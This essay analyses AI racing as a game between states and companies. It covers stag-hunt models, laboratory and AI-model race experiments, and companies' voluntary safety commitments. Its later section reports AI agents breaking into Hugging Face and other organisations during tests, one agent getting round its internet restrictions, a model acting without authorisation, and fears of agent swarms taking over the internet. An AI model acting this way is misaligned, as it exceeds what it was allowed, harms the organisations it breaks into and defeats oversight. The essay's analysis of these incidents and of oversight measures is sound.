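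Lower stakes make restraint easier too. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, perhaps because the loser shares in the new technology, the cutoffs for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues find that uncertainty about the technology also helps. They describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas it makes the winner harder to predict and racing less effective.

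Their "pause" is milder than the moratorium they argue for. When both states pause in the model, one still builds superintelligence and wins, but without any risk. If a moratorium means nobody builds it, a state that breaks the moratorium has no competitor and can be more confident of winning. Suppose equal states value the present situation at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing. A state would then break a real moratorium unless *C* was above 2.3, compared with 1.6 for the model's pause.

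Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger as high. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the international declaration signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so part of their evidence was out of date by the time they published. The directives of June 2026 suggest that his administration later took some risks more seriously, though Trump himself still called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax in September.

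### Why beliefs drive the result

A government acts on its own estimate of the danger and on its guess about its rival's. Suppose American and Chinese leaders both put the chance at 20%. The game is then a stag hunt, as in the middle column of the forum essay's table. If American leaders mistakenly think that China's estimate is 5%, they will expect China to race and will race too. China, seeing this, does better by racing as well. Both governments would end up with −18 instead of 0, even though they agreed about the danger.

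How much a state in a stag hunt needs to trust its rival depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is:

| Perceived chance of losing control | Trust needed (lowest chance that the rival holds back) |
|---|---|
| 12% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

A government that fears AI more can therefore cooperate with a less trustworthy partner, but a greater fear of losing to the rival raises the level of trust it needs. If the payoff for being beaten were −30 instead of −10, a state that saw a 20% chance of losing control would need to think its rival at least 62% likely to hold back, rather than 44%, before holding back itself.

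Some disagreements are harder to resolve through trust. If China's estimate really is 5% and America's is 20%, China will race whatever America does, and better communication would only confirm this. New evidence about the technology, such as a serious accident or experiments that both countries accept, might still raise China's estimate above 10%. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires common knowledge of the risks and a way for each country to check what the other is doing.

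Trump's September remarks do not describe a prisoner's dilemma. If the feared disasters "won't happen", the chance of losing control is zero, and in the forum essay's model it is then no worse for both sides to race than for both to hold back. His November remarks come closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because he granted that AI carries risks but thought rules might put the United States behind.

Trump also told CBS that China had no guardrails. In a stag hunt, that belief would justify racing, but it is inaccurate. Since 2023 China has required many public chatbots and similar services to pass a security assessment, though mainly to control content. Chinese officials may hold mistaken beliefs too. If they think American calls for caution are only a cover for containment, they will see little reason to respond to a sincere one.

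The two countries may not be racing for the same thing. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng argues that Americans pursue superintelligence almost as a religious quest, whereas China uses practical AI systems across its economy. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, agrees in an introduction to his essay that China's leaders have so far seemed to prefer practical uses. If they see little advantage in building superintelligence first, *A* − *B* in the RAND model is small for them, and they would have no reason to accelerate against a careful United States. American leaders could then be racing because they wrongly believe that China is too.

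However, Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's ambitions are not the same as a government's, but the Chinese government could take up such a project quickly if it came to believe that superintelligence was within reach. A cautious American government would have to worry about what China might want next year as well as what it wants now.

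### How much caution can a lead buy?

A state that is ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a gap of about four to eight months between the best open-weight and closed models. This gap is relevant because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, though it doesn't directly measure China's position.

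A seven-month lead gives a country at most seven months of extra time if its rival keeps going at full speed. The United States could stop completely for seven months or work at half speed for fourteen. Either way, it would reach any given capability seven months late, and China would have caught up by then.

TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* quotes Amodei's view that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make AI safer. On Epoch's average, the United States' lead could provide about half of a one-year delay, and the rest would have to come from China slowing down too. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly argues that the pause Anthropic proposed, on the condition that others joined, would depend on both American and Chinese laboratories taking part.

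China could take longer than seven months to catch up if its developers rely on American progress. If they advanced at only 60% of their usual speed without new American models and research to learn from, a complete American stop could last nearly twelve months before China caught up. But the lead may already be shorter in some areas. Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, a commentary from a conservative American think tank, suggests that cheap Chinese open-weight models may have nearly matched the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable within a month. The claim is tentative and the article opposes heavier regulation, but if the claim is true, a lead in general capability is a poor guide to how long a particular dangerous skill stays in one country.

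The same seven months also matter more if progress is about to accelerate. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a few months could decide everything will not want to use any of them for caution. A person who expects steady progress and gradual effects on the economy and the armed forces could reasonably use most of them that way, but probably also sees less need for a pause.

The United States has tried to lengthen its lead. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get a licence before giving customers access to advanced American chips. According to Business Standard, the aim was to stop China from using chips abroad that it cannot buy at home. Roussel and colleagues' model gives this approach some support, since a leader with an 88% chance of winning can pause in circumstances where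 a leader with a 73% chance would race.

In their draft, Stafford and colleagues suggest that controls would make China less likely to take risks if they left it far behind. But if China were only slightly behind and convinced that the United States wanted to hold it down permanently, it would be the kind of close, hostile rival that they consider most likely to cut corners. With an average gap of seven months, China looks closer to the second position. The United States would also have to use the time it gained for safety, and a government that regards AI risk as a hoax would be more likely to use it to extend the lead.

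Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI systems and infrastructure more resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's AI, regardless of who is ahead, by how much, or how fast the technology develops. Being beaten would then do a state less harm, so its government would need less trust in its rivals before it could hold back. The policy would do less about the danger that a state loses control of its own system, which is what makes the race a stag hunt.

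## How do people and AI models behave when they play such games?

Researchers use formal models to work out what a company or a state should do, given its aims and beliefs. Real players may copy each other, care about outsiders or misjudge the odds. Experimenters can observe such behaviour by paying people small sums to play the games, and they have begun to test AI models in similar ways.

### Loyalty to the group and to the whole

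The laboratory experiment closest to the regress is the nested social dilemma, in which people belong to a small group inside a larger one. Each person gets some money and decides how much to keep, how much to give to the small group and how much to give to the larger one.

Wit and Kerr (2002), in *"Me versus just us versus us all" categorization and cooperation*, had six people play as two subgroups within one collective. When the experimenters drew players' attention to themselves as individuals, to the subgroups or to the collective, players gave more to that level. Players gave least to the collective when they thought of themselves as two subgroups. They gave it more when the experimenters made the members of either subgroup stand out as individuals, or gave players something in common with members of the other subgroup. If people react to political language in the same way, describing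 AI as a contest between countries could weaken support for a common solution.

A more direct test compares a game in which people can give only to the whole group with one in which they can also give to a smaller group. Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2025), in *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, ran such a test with 171 groups of six. In each of 20 rounds, every player got a coin worth five pence to keep or invest. If at least four of the six invested in the whole group, all six received two coins each. In a second version, players could instead invest in their own subgroup of three, whose members received two coins each if at least two of them did so.

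| | Whole group only | Subgroup option added | Subgroup option, higher payoff for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins invested in the whole | 68.1% | 44.7% | 60.7% |
| Coins invested in own subgroup | – | 26.9% | 12.1% |
| Coins kept | 31.9% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Average earnings (coins) | 34.6 | 32.4 | 41.6 |

People gave about a third less to the whole group when the subgroup was added. They kept roughly as many coins as before, so they had shifted their giving to the subgroup. They also earned slightly less on average, even though the subgroup gave them another way to earn. In the third version, Pilgrim and colleagues raised the payoff for reaching the global target from 2 coins to 2.5, which restored about two-thirds of the lost giving to the whole group.

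Loyalty to the small group may not explain the whole drop, because players also had to guess where the others would put their coins. A coin paid off only if it helped to reach a target, which makes the game closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. A subgroup that reached its target did no direct harm to the other subgroup, whereas a country that wins an AI race may do so at its rival's expense.

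In *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups* (2018), Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues used a game in which helping one's own team could harm the other team. The players, mostly students in Amsterdam, formed two teams of four and had ten units each. A player who kept a unit got €1. If the player gave it to the team, each of the four members got €0.50, and if the player gave it to everyone, all eight got €0.25 each. In a harmful version of the game, a unit given to the team also cost each member of the other team €0.25.

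In the first experiment, with 101 players, 65% gave more to their team than to everyone and 20% did the opposite. The shares were almost identical in a second experiment with 174 players. Some of this may be self-interest, since a player got back €0.50 from each unit given to the team and only €0.25 from each unit given to everyone. But when giving to the team hurt the other side, players gave their team less on average, 2.8 units instead of 3.7 in the first experiment and 2.7 instead of 3.6 in the second.

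The drop came from players whom a separate test had classed as prosocial, meaning they tended to value other people's outcomes. They made up about half of the second sample. The other half gave their team the same amount whether or not it hurt the outsiders. Many of these students would not have ignored the harm to foreign labs, as the governments in the four-lab example do, but they had only a few euros at stake and no voters or shareholders to answer to.

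How strongly people favour the smaller group also varies from place to place. *Globalization and human cooperation* (Buchan, Grimalda and colleagues, 2009) reports a nested game played by adults in Iran, South Africa, Argentina, Russia, Italy and the United States. According to *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation*, each player divided ten tokens, worth about $5 in all, between envelopes marked Personal, Local and World. People in more globalised countries gave more to the World envelope. *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023), a further analysis of experiments in these six countries, found that people who identified with all of humanity were no less committed to local and national goals.

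Favouring one's own country seems to be very common. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports an experiment in which 18,411 people played a prisoner's dilemma with compatriots, foreigners and partners of unknown nationality. Players cooperated more with compatriots, to a similar degree in all the countries, whether their choices were public or private. A leader who puts the nation first is therefore doing what many citizens would do. However, these players were choosing whom to cooperate with in a small game, and they did not have to weigh a danger that also threatened their own country.

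### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to act as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, after seeing the previous choices and each player's accumulated risk and progress.

In each round, a player who chose Safe moved forward 1 step, and one who chose Unsafe moved 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in every round. Against a Safe rival, a player earned 2.4 points for Unsafe and 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe rival, 2 for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race had nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 points, which tied players split.

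Players who won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum would face a 30% risk. Losers kept their points from the rounds and faced no setback.

The next table shows what these rules imply for players who make the same choice in every round.

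| Average payoff to one player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

With a 10% maximum there is no dilemma, because both players do slightly better by racing than by holding back. In the other two columns the game looks like a stag hunt, but players could mix Safe and Unsafe rounds, which brings back the temptation to play Unsafe. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round wins by half a step. Even with the 90% maximum, that round carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the average payoff is about 99 points instead of 59.

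Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one. They found no difference. They also could not predict players' choices from a test of risk attitudes that the players took before the race. They then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 players made after the first round.

Most clearly, people followed their rival. If a player was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just played Unsafe. The same habit can also favour restraint, since players were more likely to switch to Safe after their rival had played it. Pacing between two companies relies on this kind of matching.

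The evidence for the effect in the study's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival had chosen Safe, the estimates point slightly the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that they found all these associations after their original predictions had failed, and that the associations do not isolate causes.

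People also responded less sharply to the payoffs than theory suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han built a computer model in which successful strategies spread through a population. In its standard setting, the dominant strategy under the 60% maximum is to start Unsafe and then copy the rival, so players who all follow it never play Safe. Under the 90% maximum, the dominant strategy is to start Safe and then copy, so Unsafe is never played if everyone follows it. Real players behaved much the same under both maximums, and the model fitted their choices best when it included a lot of random behaviour. This is a reason to be cautious about the precise cutoffs in formal race models, since real decision-makers may not notice when they cross one.

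The experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition, because every player had a rival. It also leaves out the most worrying feature of an AI race, which is that one party's risks can harm its rivals and the public. In the game, a setback hit only the player who had taken the risk. Players often chose Unsafe even though bearing all the harm themselves might be expected to make them more careful. However, a danger to everyone might have deterred the prosocial players when a private loss did not.

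Each "company" was one person, with no board or safety team and no chance to negotiate. Discussion inside an organisation might produce more careful decisions, but psychologists have found that groups tend to compete more than individuals do. In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a function of trust and categorization* (2005), this difference was somewhat greater among people prone to guilt, so hiring conscientious staff may not be enough to keep a company from competing aggressively.

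### AI models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the two-player race with seven AI models, most of them small, cheap versions of their makers' products (*Humans Are More Diverse*). The team included Fernández Domingos and Han. Each model played against a copy of itself, and its choices in the first five rounds could be compared with those of 340 people from the original experiment.

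People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%. But Pham and colleagues found that a rival's last move, by far the best predictor of what a person would do next, was of very little use in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's next choice. Claude Sonnet 5 followed its rival, as people did, but chose Unsafe much less often than they did.

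Pham and colleagues describe the models' policies as more extreme than people's. Individual human players were spread across almost the whole range from always Safe to always Unsafe, while most models kept to a narrow band. When a program sorted the races into eleven common patterns, the human players' races covered all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

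Choosing the same option almost every time was sometimes sensible. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, where racing left both sides slightly better off, and almost never when it was 90%. This was closer to the theoretical prediction than anything people did. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time at every risk level.

The 340 people varied more than the 60 runs of one model, which is not surprising because the runs are in some ways more like a single person playing repeatedly. The model's narrower range of behaviour would matter if many organisations relied on it, because they could all make the same mistake at once.

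A line of instruction about risk changed the models' play far more than people's own attitudes to risk changed theirs. Pham and colleagues told models that the executive they were playing had one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious attitude to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that used a model to make such decisions could therefore largely determine the answer by how it worded the instructions, perhaps without meaning to.

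Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. When they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, its choices depended partly on which letter stood for which action. The test does not show how well the seven models followed the race, and their choices may reflect the wording as much as the incentives.

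Pham and colleagues also tried races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of rounds respectively, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. Formal models give conflicting answers on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, and these results don't settle the question because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players.

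### AI models as advisers

A minister or chief executive is more likely to ask an AI model for advice than to put it in charge of a race. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 models respond to 1,535 invented dilemmas based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister has to choose between limiting autonomous weapons and building them faster, while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to build them faster.

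Each model played against a copy of itself once, without communicating. The table shows how often five of the models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
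| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Flash came close to what game theory recommends for a selfish player, defecting when that gives it a higher payoff and cooperating when it predicts that the other player will too. GPT-5.2 did the reverse, cooperating more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. The average cooperation rate in the stag hunt is low, but choosing the safer option is defensible without any evidence about what the other player will do.

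How a problem was presented also changed the models' answers. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish equilibrium about 91% of the time. An official who reduces an arms race to a table of payoffs before consulting a model may therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes what the weapons do.

Cobben and colleagues then told six of the models that some institution was available to help. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the games, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In chicken, crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages, because models often drove straight on once told that the other side would swerve. An assurance that would help in a stag hunt can be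 dangerous in chicken, where each side then expects to press ahead safely. But the models only read a description of these institutions, so the study did not test whether anyone could build a mediator that two hostile states would trust.

The scenarios are artificial. GPT-5.1 both wrote and checked them, though two people who classified a sample of 30 by game largely agreed with each other. The models seldom showed signs of recognising that they were being tested. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may answer differently.

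The benchmark also treats cooperation as success, which is reasonable when a model plays against a copy of itself. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the average score fell by 6 points, and the most cooperative models took most of the loss. If one defence minister followed Claude Opus 4.5's advice to limit autonomous weapons while the rival followed Grok 4.1 Fast's advice to accelerate, the first country would get its worst outcome.

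## Have companies' voluntary commitments changed their incentives?

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have made safety promises that no law required. Such a promise changes a company's incentives if breaking it would harm the company, for example through lost staff, lost customers or a lawsuit, or if keeping it reassures rivals enough that they hold back too. One can judge each promise by what the company promised to do, whether this depended on its rivals, who could check, and how breaking it would harm the company.

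### Early promises and a rewritten one

The Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

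The Seoul promise applied whatever rivals did, so every signatory had formally agreed to restrain itself even if others did not. But each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had reached them, so a company that set them high enough could keep its promise without ever slowing down. Several signatories missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework, and nobody had the power to penalise them.

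Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. A model reached level 3 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use biological weapons. Anthropic then had to protect the model better against theft and block dangerous answers. If it could not do so immediately, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release.

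In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might reach that level. Competitors were hurrying to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful. Anthropic accepted a short delay despite commercial pressure, but it never had to choose between breaking its rule and accepting a long one.

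A year later Anthropic removed the strictest part of the rule, the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new policy therefore binds the company least in a close race, which is when developers cut the most corners in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic's defenders can reply that stopping in a close race would achieve little, since rivals would largely carry on, as they do in Gan's example with three labs. But the change also showed rivals that Anthropic could rewrite a promise once keeping it looked burdensome, and that the visible consequence was some bad publicity.

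In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that the company would never have to keep the pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse. Conditional offers are still useful in a stag hunt, but only if the companies can verify that each has met the condition, which they could not do in June.

### Pauses after an incident

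In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August.

On 20 September another agent got round its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Within days OpenAI paused again, suspending most training and testing of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links the pause to this incident and others. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns about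 the model, which sometimes acted without authorisation.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. At the end of August, it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Even a company that cares only about winning has reasons to pause after an incident like these. It has to find out how the agents escaped before they do it again, and it may face investigators, lawsuits and nervous customers. These reasons apply no matter how fast its rivals are moving, so the pause is weak evidence of whether the company would hold back under competitive pressure without such an incident.

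A pause is weaker evidence that a company is cautious when it follows a serious incident, because cautious and purely competitive companies then behave much more alike. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose outsiders think a company is equally likely to be either kind. If a cautious company would pause 90% of the time after an incident and a competitive one 80%, a pause raises the estimated chance that the company is cautious only from 50% to 53%. If a cautious company would pause 30% of the time without an incident and a competitive one 5%, a pause raises that estimate to 86%.

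OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). It had also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Both decisions may have hurt OpenAI commercially, but a model that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell to a bank, and the company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing in early September.

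The suspension was temporary. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that OpenAI announced still more powerful models in the following months. The pauses still count against the belief that a frontier developer cannot stop at all without falling behind, because OpenAI stopped for a while and remained one of the leaders.

### Letting outsiders in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet. He called for pacing AI development and for outsiders to confirm that companies took enough time to make their models safe.

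Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic could take the first step alone, and Amodei committed it to doing so immediately. Altman called this a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

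Google's conduct illustrates why outsiders might want an evaluator inside the company with the right to report incidents. Its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, but according to KTVU, Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Such an evaluator could have shortened the four-month delay.

METR, the evaluation organisation Benton was joining, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, to 29 October. It had access to internal data and interviewed staff. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

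The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised both companies for letting evaluators in but concluded that neither had delivered the full access it had promised. He noted that companies have intellectual property to protect, so giving evaluators real employee-like access is expensive and annoying even for companies with nothing else to hide.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing depends on each firm seeing the other's progress quickly, and METR's figure is still too rough for that. It ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, so if Anthropic slowed down by a third, from 2 times to about 1.3 times, a rival could not be sure that anything had changed.

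The evaluators also cannot force a company to slow down. METR found that Anthropic was accelerating, but the pledge did not require Anthropic to respond. A company that no longer wants evaluators can end the arrangement, although the evaluators could then tell the public why they had left.

### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how closely it follows human values and intentions. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety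 concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January.

Unlike the June offer, the six-week delay did not depend on what rivals did. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would have used up half of it.

Smaller-scale research continues during the pause and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also still sells its existing models, including two it released on 9 November. But it moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Reassigning staff is harder to reverse than a scheduled pause, so it may be the better sign that the company means what it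 says.

Delaying all of Anthropic's profits by six weeks would cost shareholders about 1% of the company's value, or $14 billion, by the method used earlier for a six-month delay. The true figure could be lower because only one model is late, or higher if a rival takes the lead. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have liked the news, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. A 1% loss would be impossible to detect in a price change that large.

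Few people outside Anthropic can check whether the delay happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a blatant pretence.

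The one piece of legally significant evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, in which it had already told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It listed the decision among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. Because a company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, even the otherwise scathing Tech Trenches post accepts that Anthropic postponed something. However, securities law does not punish a company for ending a delay early.

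In the invented example above, a pause without an incident raised the estimated chance that a company was cautious to 86%. If a competitive company loses little by pausing and gains good publicity, it might announce a pause 20% of the time instead of 5%, and the estimate would rise only to 60%. How much outsiders can learn from Anthropic's delay therefore depends on how much Anthropic lost by it, which mainly Anthropic knows.

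Amodei also said that for the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, although safety, alignment and security work may go ahead. The rule is meant to weaken the loop in which each model helps to build the next.

Anthropic's last two rounds of releases were 48 days apart. If new models finish training at that rate, the two-week rule covers 29% of the time. But researchers can keep using the previous model during those two weeks, so they lose only the new model's improvements over it. The company also decides for itself which work counts as safety research.

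Anthropic made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year without having pledged to do so. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. However, keeping a model off the market does not by itself stop a company from using it in its own research.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the industry limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, because even a system that does what people want could escape their control if they no longer understood it. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before crossing each capability threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

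Altman and Brockman defended commercial competition, which they said gave people choice and prevented a concentration of power. They wanted common standards so that a careful company would not fall behind a careless one. They wrote that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. A company in a stag hunt would describe its position this way, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to.

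They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked every other frontier lab to promise the same. They did not define the point at which a company would have to stop, although the promise sounds unconditional. According to InfoCom, they also left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments might play.

According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on 22 November. For the first threshold, a company would have to show that people can reliably monitor what its model is doing. To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI would rely mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower scores being better. A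 perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

Pachocki concedes that such figures are hard to compare between labs. One reason is that models divide text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 200. If the first model's perplexity is 10, the second's is only about 3.2, the square root of 10, because it spreads the same total uncertainty over twice as many predictions.

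Perplexity also doesn't capture gains from techniques such as letting a model reason step by step before it answers, so a company could stay below a threshold while its systems became much more capable. OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures over time, which is a concession because they are commercially sensitive. But it calculates them with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

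### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator is to make an independent assessment, and a committee of independent directors is to make sure the company fixes any problems.

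The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legal duties. It also has no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). A company could therefore pick a lenient auditor, and outsiders would struggle to compare companies' results.

The main American competitors signed together, so none of them falls behind the others by paying for the same checks, as a company could if it made the promise alone. But the checks cost little compared with losing the lead, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

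On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, which CNA (2026) lists. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027 minimum internal standards are due, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance. The deadlines make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor, but it will take longer to find out whether the auditor sees anything important.

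| Commitment | Depends on rivals? | Who can check it | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2024 | No | Mostly the company itself | Criticism |
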